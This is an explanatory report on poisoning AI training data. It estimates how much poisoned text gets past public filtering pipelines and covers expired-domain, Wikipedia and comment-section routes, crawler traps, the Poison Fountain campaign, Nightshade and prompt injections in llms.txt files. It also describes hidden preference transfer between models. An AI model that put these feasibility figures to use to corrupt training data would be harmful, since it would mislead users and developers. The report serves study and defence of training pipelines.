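The forecast isn't fully independent, since Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper. But the definitions explain some apparent disagreements. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

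Schaeffer and colleagues also used a simple model of word frequencies to calculate how many generations total collapse would take, even if each generation's text replaced all the earlier data. The number grows in proportion to the amount of data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect. Rare material would disappear much sooner, so the estimate is of little use for obscure subjects.

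### Model-written text on the web and in training plans

The web already contains a lot of model-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the errors of their AI detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, the share would pass 50% in late 2029. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, those with the most important links pointing to them, and 27.5% on the least central. These figures measure exposure to model output rather than damage, because many of the pages may be accurate.

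Developers also add model-written text on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did in midtraining. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, report that developers use it in almost every stage of training. They commonly have a model rephrase web pages or write textbooks, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares these two methods. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data.

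Unlike in the toy loop, these developers can choose which outputs to keep. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems and the developer keeps only the answers that match a known solution. The next model then trains only on correct answers. The answer key adds information that the first model lacked. Developers can similarly check code by running it, but history and medical advice are harder to check.

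Repeated training on purely synthetic data can still do harm. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which it brought diminishing and eventually negative returns, and describes keeping real human data in the mix as the standard remedy. Researchers have not settled how much human data is needed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares may not be enough, as well as studies in which enough human data did prevent collapse. Removing the synthetic text instead would require finding it, and *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier research on collapse offers no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

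### When a single dose of poison would grow

For a single dose to grow, models must write poisoned text more often than they read it, and enough of that text must reach the next training set. A simple formula can show how much is enough. Let *s* be the poison's share of the training text on a topic, as before, and suppose that a share *a* × *s* of what the trained model writes on that topic is poisoned. Model output makes up a fraction *m* of the next training set's text on the topic. The rest comes from an archive in which the poison share remains at its starting value, *s*₀. Then

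next *s* = (1 − *m*)*s*₀ + *m* × *a* × *s*

If the model copies the poison exactly as often as it occurred (*a* = 1), *s* stays at *s*₀. The regression result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If an attacker shifts the training labels once, in the fifth generation, every later model inherits a fifth of the shift.

If *m* is 24%, matching the share of web pages with AI text, and *a* is 2, the poison share rises by 46% and then levels off. It keeps growing only if *m* × *a* exceeds 1, which at this *m* would require the model to write poison at more than four times its rate in the training data.

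Small doses are unlikely to be amplified like this. Chatbots often favour their more probable answers, which suppresses minority views. A common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. With two competing answers, a poisoned answer with a probability of 10% then appears only 1.2% of the time, while one with a probability of 60% appears 69% of the time. Poisoned answers can therefore become more common where they are already the majority. Even then, *a* is always below 2, so the growth can continue only if model output makes up more than half of the text on the topic.

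To measure how much poison passes from one model to the next, Liang and colleagues poisoned models with standard targeted attacks, had them answer ordinary questions and searched the answers for poison. It appeared in less than 0.1% of them, mainly because people rarely ask about the poisoned subjects. In three large question sets, at most 0.24% of the questions were relevant. Low transmission isn't guaranteed, though, because they also designed an attack that did spread through synthetic data. The 0.1% figure also covers only visible poison, and the *Phantom Transfer* experiment showed that a preference can pass between models through answers that never mention it. General poisoning wouldn't be confined to rare questions, but it would still need *m* × *a* to exceed 1.

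Old archives keep *m* low, and filters lower *a* when they remove faulty text. Programmers also lower *a* when they discard code that fails, although subtle errors can survive. However, Olmo 3's quality filter favoured pages that resemble chatbot answers, so fluent model output could make up a larger share of the training data than of the web. An attacker who interferes in every generation is harder to stop than one who acts once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that malicious selection of the training data can disrupt repeated training.

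A small dose of poison on an established subject is therefore unlikely to grow if the developer has a large archive and reasonable filters. The archive doesn't protect against poison on subjects that didn't exist when it was collected. If a new software library appears in 2027 and models write most of the pages about it, *m* could be close to 1. If most of the early pages gave the same wrong instruction, it could then spread from one generation to the next until somebody tested it against the library.

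## Audits of the data supply: how much poison could get in and survive filtering

All of these estimates apply to poison already in the training data. Researchers can use public crawls and public filtering software to estimate how much poison would get into the data, without training a model.

### How many documents a given share takes

FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, contains 15 trillion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of a corpus that size would take 15 billion tokens. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, an attacker would need about 9 million documents to reach 0.1% and about 89 million to reach 1%. At 840 tokens per document, the average in Olmo 3's cleaned web data, the attacker would need twice as many.

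Nine million documents is about 36,000 times the number that produced a backdoor, and it is a noticeable part of a whole web crawl. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with 0.7 billion new addresses. Nine million documents would be 0.4% of that release, and 89 million would be 4%. The crawl is not growing in a way that would help a campaign hide. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports a larger release, with 2.61 billion pages and 747 million new addresses.

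A campaign could spread its documents over many monthly crawls. But 9 million must remain after filtering, so it would have to publish many more.

### What an outsider can control

A campaign can put poison on its supporters' own websites, but it might also be able to alter other people's text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a dataset an outsider could alter with little money and no inside knowledge.

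Some image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. If a site's owner lets its domain name lapse, somebody else can buy the name and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. In ten such datasets, between 0.29% and 6.5% of the images were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

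The team bought some of the domains and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, without serving any altered images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a local simulation of targeted poisoning, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The team also checked two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

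The fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. Six of the datasets now include hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But in one dataset of 3.3 million images, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million still online in 2023 matched the originals exactly. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, most of which their owners had probably just resized or saved in another format. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

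Collections such as FineWeb distribute the text itself, so an attacker cannot change them later by buying an expired domain. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on snapshots of its articles that it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot. The team estimated that, without countermeasures, an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

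The team doubts that anybody would reach these rates, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans offenders. Holding each snapshot back for a day would give trusted editors time to correct about 90% of the bad edits. Even if 6.5% of Wikipedia were poisoned, that would be a small part of a modern training set. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data, according to Graf and colleagues, so the poisoned share would be about 0.004%. Repeating Wikipedia five times in the data would raise that to about 0.02%.

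Graf and colleagues have since measured a wider route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They posted nothing. They took 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, swapped real comments for short poisoned ones in their own copies, and ran the copies through text extraction and Olmo 3's filters. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of the remaining pages survived filtering. For a randomly chosen page in the crawl, the chance of carrying poison into the finished dataset is therefore

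0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. General poisoning is much harder this way because comments are short. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Suppose a campaign left one comment on every page that accepts comments, and that pages in general survive filtering about as often as pages with ordinary comments do (7.2%). Poison would then appear in nearly 2% of the finished documents but make up only about 0.1% of the tokens.

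The team found no such opening in automated advertising, because crawlers don't save the text of the advertisements. They also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which up to 0.1% of the tokens were poison that favoured one of two rival companies. The models leaned towards the favoured company. After post-training on worked examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

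### How much text the public pipelines keep

Other datasets are filtered differently from Olmo 3's, and the differences matter to a poisoner. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) used simple rules for almost all of their filtering. They dropped pages from 4.6 million blocklisted domains, then pages not in English, which left 48% of the documents. Rules against repetition, odd lengths and too many symbols left 23%, and removing duplicates left a little over 10%. They avoided quality classifiers for fear of introducing biases.

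Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which contained 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Removing duplicates cut this to 20 trillion, and further filtering rules cut it to 15 trillion.

Their method for finding near-copies shows why endless variations on one page are a poor form of poison. The software lists every run of five consecutive words in a page and reduces the list to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. The chance that two pages agree on any one number equals their similarity *J*, which is the share of all the five-word runs in the two pages that both contain. The software treats the pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group, so

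chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴

This probability is 77% when *J* is 0.75 and over 99.9% when it is 0.9. The software also links matches into chains, so if page A matches B and B matches C, only one of the three survives, even if A and C are not much alike. A large family of variants therefore tends to shrink to a few documents.

FineWeb's team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together. In an old snapshot, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% removed, apparently because good pages tend to stay online and turn up in many crawls. The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online can appear in FineWeb once for every snapshot that captured it. A poisoned page that nobody took down could be repeated in the same way.

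Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) filtered much more strictly in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens from every Common Crawl release before 2023 and compared many quality filters by training models on the filtered data. The best filter was a simple classifier trained to recognise helpful answers, and keeping only the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping the top 15% or 20%. Their final dataset, DCLM-baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's quality filter takes a similar approach.

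| Dataset | Starting point | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Common Crawl | About 5 trillion tokens | A little over 10% |
| FineWeb | 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering | 15 trillion tokens | 42% of the starting point |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 1.3 trillion tokens | 9% of FineWeb |
| DCLM-baseline | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion tokens | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3, web pages | 252.6 billion documents | 3.15 billion documents | 1.2% |

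FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated most educational. Penedo and colleagues had an AI model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained the classifier on those grades, and kept pages that it scored 3 or higher. With the same amount of training text, models trained on FineWeb-Edu rather than FineWeb scored 37% instead of 33% on a broad knowledge test and 57% instead of 46% on a science test. Developers have good reason to discard most of the web even if no one is poisoning it.

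### Which kinds of poison the filters catch

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested the filters on material from real anti-AI tools. (This Zhang team is separate from the two whose training experiments appear above.) They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and produced pages with two crawler traps, programs that lead a crawler through an endless series of generated pages. They ran all of this material through rebuilt versions of public pipelines, including that of C4, an older and widely used web dataset. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived.

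| Text | FineWeb's filters | C4's filters | DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, a trap that produces word-chain text | 5.6% to 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine, a trap that produces titles and links | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Nepenthes generates gibberish by choosing each word according to what tends to follow the previous ones in real writing. Its pages therefore have normal word lengths and punctuation, and they passed the crudest rules, but each pipeline removed most of them at a later step. FineWeb's and C4's filters passed a much larger share of pages from a trap that a blogger had built. Of its 55 distinct pages in Common Crawl, FineWeb passed 38 and C4 passed 35, because the layout resembled an ordinary article. DCLM's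 classifier rejected pages from this trap that the rules had let through.

Poison Fountain's prose survived FineWeb's filters less often than ordinary English web pages did, and C4's about as often. It survived both more often than web pages in all languages, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English, and these pipelines discard the rest. The comparison with English pages assumes that all the surviving ordinary pages were English, which gives survival rates of about 31% under FineWeb's filters and 54% under C4's. The DCLM figures are too rough for this comparison because they rest on one surviving Poison Fountain document and about four ordinary pages.

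None of the filters detected the errors in Poison Fountain's prose. One sample, for example, reports in normal sports-page English on a baseball game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. Some filters did remove the prose, but only because most of it looks like technical documentation, and a rule about the form of words discards much of that genre, including genuine documentation.

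Classifiers were no better at detecting falsehood. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier directly, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain prose scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages from the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the poisoned prose an average score of 1.21 out of 5 and FineWeb's own text 1.14. FineWeb-Edu requires a score of 3, so it would probably exclude most of the poison and most other text as well.

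Many developers now use an AI model to rewrite web pages, which also removes one kind of poison more reliably than the other. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims. The *Phantom Transfer* experiment produced poison that was even harder to find because it contained no false claims.

### Faulty code

Code matters more than prose for Poison Fountain's stated purpose. Zhang and colleagues ran its code through the filters of StarCoder2, a public code model, and 93.6% of the files passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Three annotators found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain files before filtering and in 65.2% of those that passed, so the filters hardly changed the proportion of files with errors.

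These filters check the form of a program, and Poison Fountain's code was 99.7% syntactically valid. Only 3.0% of its files imported a library that the checker could not find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a large public collection of source code. A filter that rejected such files would remove a larger share of the good code than of the poison.

Asking an AI model to find the errors did not work well either. Six models received the same instructions as the human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 against one another. Models built or trained specially for this job might do better, and running a program can reveal errors that reading it does not.

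The 93.6% survival rate applies only to code that reaches a public repository, because StarCoder2 takes its files from repositories, not web pages. Somebody would have to upload the poison there, and at least one tool already automates this. Faulty code on an ordinary website must first pass the web-text filters. C4 drops any page that contains a curly bracket, and FineWeb adopted the same rule. Because curly brackets are so common in programming, the rule removes a lot of code, both good and bad. Pipelines designed to retain code found on web pages would be more exposed.

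The annotators found no errors in about a third of the Poison Fountain files in the sample. If those files really had none, a campaign would have to supply about 1.5 times as many files as the number of faulty ones it wanted.

### What the crawl audits found

Zhang and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for output that real tools had already served. They collected web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, narrowed 173 candidates to eight that served generated text or code to the public, and downloaded every archived page from those eight. Three of them had tool output in the monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

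| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| Home-made trap | 179 | 55 |

Another 4,353 documents came from two more sites, both run by the developer of Iocaine. If each of the six crawls was about as large as August's, together they contained nearly 13 billion pages. The documents from all five sites would then make up about one page in 2.6 million, and Poison Fountain's 14 documents about one in 900 million.

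The team then looked for the same material in FineWeb, whose latest text came from June 2025, when Nepenthes was already running but Poison Fountain did not yet exist. They searched two crawls' worth of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls. In the survival tests, FineWeb's filters passed about 3% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have got through. This match makes the other survival rates more believable.

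The audit also suggests that one website can contribute only a limited number of pages. Nepenthes can generate new pages endlessly, yet Common Crawl captured only about 85 a month. The average in the August release was 65 pages per domain. Common Crawl captured more from Iocaine's two sites, about 360 distinct documents each per month, but that is still very few for sites that can generate pages without end. A campaign would have to recruit many sites to get around whatever limits a crawler sets on the pages it takes from each one.

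A rough estimate of how many is

sites = documents needed ÷ (survival rate × pages captured per site per month × months)

Putting 9 million poisoned documents into the corpus within a year, or 0.1% of the total, would take about 88,000 sites that served crawlers nothing but poison. This assumes 65 captures per site each month and FineWeb's 13% survival rate for poisoned prose. With C4's looser filters, it would take about 23,000 sites. If every site supplied as much as Iocaine's did, the FineWeb figure would fall to about 16,000. Reaching 1% of the corpus would take ten times as many sites in each case. By the first calculation, three sites could place 250 documents in a year.

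These numbers assume documents of 1,680 tokens and a developer who relies on Common Crawl. Companies' own crawlers may visit some sites much more often. Website owners who join Poison Fountain pass its output to crawlers through their own domains, so the team could check only disclosed sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site on their list did not appear in Common Crawl. Searching the archive for known text would not help much, since the service generates new text for every request. The totals are therefore a minimum, and they don't measure how common crawler traps are on the web as a whole.

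Common Crawl examined all 584,107 llms.txt files in its July 2026 crawl. Site owners use these files to describe their sites to AI models. A few of the files contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. These injections affect a model when it fetches the file, but they could also enter training data.

### Text that a campaign cannot reach

A developer who distrusted recent web data could train on older data instead. Li and colleagues collected 240 trillion tokens, all from before 2023. Filtering left 3.8 trillion, about two thirds the size of Olmo 3's whole training mixture. Looser filtering would keep more text, but its average quality would be lower.

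Licensed books, journals and news archives are also largely out of a campaign's reach, but there is little evidence on how much web text they could replace. Penedo and colleagues note that each curated source takes separate work and yields limited text. Adding such sources doesn't always improve a model. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their best web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer pages, the average score on their core tests fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same additions raised the scores of models trained on less carefully filtered web text.

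Some of the later progress in a model's training doesn't depend on web text. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their largest reasoning model for about five days. After releasing it, they continued the run for another 21 days on 224 processors and released an updated model. The model learns from its own answers at this stage, so a poisoned web page can't directly affect this training unless the developer takes the problems or the answer key from the web.

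Old archives don't cover new subjects, though, so developers still need fresh web text or retrieval to cover them. A monthly crawl with 0.7 billion new addresses may contain only a few hundred pages about a newly released software library, and a small campaign could publish that many.

Honest sites are becoming harder to crawl. Zhang and colleagues cite research which found that over 28% of the most actively maintained important sources in C4 completely blocked AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block them too. If enough honest sites close while poisoned ones stay open, poison will make up a larger share of the available text even if nobody adds more.

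Outsiders don't know how well the leading companies' filters work. Penedo and colleagues describe methods for preparing training data as "closely guarded trade secrets", and operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store. The leading companies can afford checks that public projects cannot, such as running code at scale or having strong models compare a page's claims with other sources. They also have a reason to look for poison, which the makers of FineWeb did not have in 2024. But many supporters aim their poison at the companies' own crawlers, so those crawlers may be collecting more of it than Common Crawl does.

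## Campaigns and contamination observed in the field

Nobody outside the AI companies can see what their crawlers collect, so the public evidence on real campaigns comes mostly from open web archives and odd answers from chatbots. The table lists the best-known cases. Researchers measured a general loss of ability in only one of them, the laboratory tests of an image tool called Nightshade.

| Case | What people put online | What others observed | Training or retrieval |
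|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Faulty code and prose | 14 documents in six months of Common Crawl | Unknown |
| Crawler traps | Endless generated pages | One page in the searched part of FineWeb | Reached a training dataset; no known effect on a model |
| Nightshade | Subtly altered images | Wrong pictures from test models | Training, in the laboratory |
| Rabies story | Joke posts and a fake news article | A false search summary | Retrieval |
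| Hot-dog championship | One web page | False chatbot answers within a day | Retrieval |
| Pravda network | Millions of propaganda articles | Links in chatbot answers; about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl | Retrieval; training unknown |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | A nonsense phrase, by accident | Models that complete the phrase | Training |

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain was about a week old when The Register, a technology news site, reported on it on 11 January 2026. According to Futurism, The Register's anonymous source said the group's members worked for major US AI companies. Nobody can check this while the members stay anonymous.

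In their public statement, the members agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. The source argued that nobody could stop a technology that had already spread worldwide, and called Poison Fountain a weapon. 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a Croatian news report, says the group also considers regulation too slow and claims to have backup infrastructure in case anyone tries to shut the project down.

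The group's main technical claim is that AI has an "Achilles' heel", because a fairly small amount of malicious data can spoil a model. Supporters often cite the 250-document experiment. But when atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter pointed out that the documents in that experiment all taught a model the same response to the same phrase, while Poison Fountain generates different text for each request, with no trigger and no particular wrong answer to teach. If its mistakes share a pattern, such as reversed comparisons, a model might still learn that pattern, but correct code in its training data would counteract it.

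Supporters on Reddit aim to serve crawlers a terabyte of poisoned data a day by the end of 2026. At about 4.5 characters per token, that is some 220 billion tokens a day, and 27 days' worth would equal the size of Olmo 3's whole training mixture. However, the amount served does not reliably indicate how much reaches a model, because a crawler may fetch pages from the same site millions of times and the developer may keep almost none of them.

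The clearest sign that others have taken up the campaign is *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for the forum software Discourse. It adds links to the campaign's text that human visitors can't see. By default, it also uses robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from that text, so a company whose crawlers obey such requests would collect none of it. The plug-in shows that somebody outside the group thought the idea worth some work, but not how many forums installed it or whether any poison reached a training set.

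No public test has linked a fault in a released model to Poison Fountain. This is only weak evidence that the campaign has failed, because a company could have trained on the campaign's text without anyone outside noticing, and models trained on data from 2026 may not be available yet. Without such a test, the group's claims about damage still rest on laboratory experiments with other kinds of poison.

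Some of the critics also fight crawlers. The developer of Iocaine, one of the traps in the Common Crawl audit, objected that AI companies filter what they collect and that site owners cannot measure whether poisoning works. Fetching poison from elsewhere for every crawler that visits also increases the load on a site's servers, which owners can measure.

### Whether a public poison helps the defender

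To recruit thousands of volunteers, a campaign has to publish its poison, so AI companies can collect it too. Several people on Hacker News expected the companies to use it to improve their filters. Others replied that searching for known phrases wouldn't work because the text keeps changing. One of them posted a sample and challenged readers to spot the error at a glance. Another reader soon listed several errors, including places where the sample's documentation contradicted its code.

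A commenter on *AI Resistance* (speckx, 2026), a Hacker News discussion from April 2026, made a more general version of the argument. The commenter argued that anyone with access to a poisoning method can use it to make labelled examples, then train a classifier to detect them.

The classifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose 1% of a company's files are poisoned, and the classifier removes 90% of the poisoned files along with 5% of the good ones. About 0.1% of the remaining files are then poisoned, and the company needs about 5% more good files to replace the loss.

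Such a classifier could learn to recognize the poison by the style of the program that generates it, which is probably easier than judging whether code is correct. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the six AI models that did badly at finding errors had only written instructions, so their results don't show how well a trained classifier would do. A filter based on style might also discard legitimate code that AI models had written in a similar way.

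Others in the discussion disputed the claim that every method can be detected. One gave the example that a model can't learn to tell whether a cryptographic hash belongs to a given text. The original commenter conceded some exceptions but replied that poison has to differ from good text in some way or it would have no effect. That is true, but the difference may be whether the text is factually correct, and a classifier can't tell from the wording whether a drug's maximum dose is 40 mg or 400 mg.

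Another participant thought the companies' motives mattered more than their abilities. Nobody makes much money from a chatbot's knowledge of obscure hobbies, such as finishing a video game as fast as possible, so a company might leave errors there uncorrected. Those are also the subjects a small group could most easily poison, as the theory of rare topics predicts. Another comment compared the contest with email spam, where filtering works well only while companies keep paying for it.

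### Protest, sabotage and harm to bystanders

Supporters of data poisoning often describe it as protest. An article in Stuff (2026) compares it with civil disobedience and with sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls. Poisoning is closer to sabotage, because civil disobedience usually means breaking a rule openly and accepting the penalty, while Poison Fountain's members are anonymous and their method works best if nobody notices it.

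Poisoning is easier to defend as protest when people poison their own work. Thomson compares altered images with the make-up patterns that artists designed to defeat facial recognition, and sees both as responses to an intrusion on people's rights. On Hacker News, one commenter described poisoning as a kind of copy protection that gives the real data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that take it without asking. Another replied that Poison Fountain's own statement makes no such offer, since it describes AI itself as the threat.

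For people who accept that view, even temporary damage could be worthwhile. One commenter argued that the longer AI stays worse, the more time humanity has to act. By this standard, a campaign would only need to cause a delay long enough for somebody to use.

Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, finds it hard to see poisoning as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text. He agrees that people can manipulate AI systems fairly easily, and gives the example of Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a cat in a top hat that Google's AI search summaries described as speaking Cantonese.

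TechRadar warns that poisoning carries a huge risk of collateral damage, and 24sata's report points out that everyone who relies on search and automated summaries would suffer. When someone on Hacker News asked what would happen if a person died after following poisoned medical advice, others replied that using a chatbot for medical advice was already unsafe and that people remain responsible for acting on its answers. One commenter welcomed the prospect of the public losing trust in AI.

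These replies don't help a user who doesn't know that the answer is poisoned. Poison on a narrow subject could also hurt the few people who ask about it without changing the company's sales or the product's overall quality.

Another participant suggested that poisoning could also favour the largest companies. They already hold old archives and can pay for better filters, whereas a new competitor may depend on recent public crawls. Website owners who pass on text generated by an anonymous group also take a risk, because they are publishing material on their own sites without having read it.

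### Crawler traps

Many people who set traps for crawlers care more about the cost of running a website than about damaging models. LWN explains that scraping often uses more of a server's resources than ordinary browsing does. Companies that repeatedly send their own crawlers increase this burden, while Common Crawl reduces it by collecting pages once and sharing them with everyone.

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth mainly wastes crawlers' time by leading them into a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that blocking a crawler can backfire by alerting its operator. Cloudflare said it used real scientific facts on the pages to avoid spreading misinformation. If that material entered a training set, it would be mostly harmless filler.

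In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, the developer of Nepenthes, who uses the name Aaron, says that every page a crawler takes from his trap costs the crawler's owner money and provides nothing useful. He suggests that enough resistance might slow investment in AI or push companies to ask permission and pay for data. Critics object that the trap wastes energy. Aaron replies that AI companies would use enormous amounts of power whether or not he ran it.

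Iocaine's developer says the generated text is also meant to keep crawlers away from the real work. A company whose crawler gets junk instead of an article has less new text to train on, even if its filters remove all the junk. The training experiments with recognisable junk support this reasoning, because most of the harm came from the missing text. But the loss of one site's articles would be far too small to notice in trillions of tokens.

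In January 2026 the same developer reported about 50 million crawler requests a day. At that rate, his two sites would have received about nine billion requests in six months. Common Crawl captured only 4,353 of the trap's pages from those sites in the first half of the year, so most of the requests must have come from other crawlers. If those crawlers' owners use rules like FineWeb's, which removed every Iocaine page in the survival tests, they kept almost none of the pages they collected from the trap.

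The traps probably waste some of crawler operators' resources, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. Nobody has shown that text from a trap made a released model worse, either.

### Nightshade and LightShed

In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a poisoning tool for artists. It makes changes to a picture that people can hardly see but that alter what an image model learns from it. For example, an altered picture of a dog might teach the model something closer to a cat, and with enough such pictures, a user who asks for a dog starts to get cats. GZERO Media describes this kind of poisoning as a defence that some copyright holders use.

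In the Chicago team's tests, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, for one prompt. So few were enough because even a huge image collection contains relatively few pictures of any one subject, which makes this another case of poisoning a rare topic. The damage also spread to related words. When the team attacked many subjects at once, the model lost much of its general ability to produce meaningful pictures.

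This result is the closest case here to what campaigners against AI in general would want. It suggests that many narrow attacks can add up to broad damage, at least in image models. However, the Chicago researchers trained the models themselves and controlled which images were used. Campaigners would have to get enough altered pictures of many different subjects past a company's filters. There is no public evidence that any commercial image generator has lost quality this way.

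In 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented LightShed, which can remove the changes Nightshade makes to pictures. Because Nightshade is public, they could apply it to ordinary pictures and train a network on the results. LightShed checks whether a picture contains the changes, estimates them, and then subtracts them. It detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy.

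LightShed supports the argument that defenders can use a public poison to learn how to detect it. It also shows how a developer could recover the original picture instead of discarding the poisoned one. Faulty code is harder to repair, because a detector can flag a suspicious file without knowing what the correct version was. But a developer with plenty of other code can delete the file. Nightshade's makers could change their method to avoid LightShed, and defenders would then have to train a new detector. Pictures already online would still have the old protection.

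### Jokes that chatbots repeated

The anti-AI movement on Reddit probably had its best-known success in summer 2026, when DuckDuckGo produced a false summary about Donald Trump's death. The false story began when members of r/poisonai, a group with about 46,000 followers, posted made-up claims that JD Vance had infected Trump with rabies and that both had died.

DuckDuckGo's search assistant fairly clearly took the story from live web pages rather than from its training data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer linked to a false article on a site called WKNA49 and to an unrelated ABC News report. A model wouldn't need live links to repeat something it had learned in training, and the supposed deaths were less than three weeks old when the incident was recorded on 25 June. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the assistant, and fixed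 the answer.

The fake article made the story look better supported than it was. WKNA49 appears to run largely on AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies*, and it had taken the story from r/poisonai. So the search assistant found a second source that depended entirely on the first.

This case shows a weakness in how a search assistant chose its sources, though some accounts still describe it as poisoned training data. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), presents it as showing how vulnerable AI systems are to data poisoning.

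Gray reports that Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire. The company removes other coordinated fakes, and says that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. These figures cover spam of all kinds, so they don't show how much text people post to poison AI.

Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, produced the hot-dog ranking alone, with one page. Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog-eating technology reporters, so a chatbot that searched for the subject had little else to find. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes more serious examples, including chatbots relying on a company's fake study to answer questions about a medical product. These cases involve people with something to sell. A media researcher whom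 Gray interviewed similarly says that poisoning groups do much the same thing as brands that try to get chatbots to mention their products.

Hacker News users tried something similar on training data, as a joke. They invented a golf game called Qwitzatteracht and wrote comments about it in the hope of misleading future models. During the April 2026 discussion, one of them asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT took the name for a misspelling of Kwisatz Haderach, a term from the novel *Dune*. This was one question to one chatbot, but it fits the other evidence. A few comments can stay on the web for years without a model learning them, even though a single new page can change a chatbot's answer within a day if the chatbot retrieves it.

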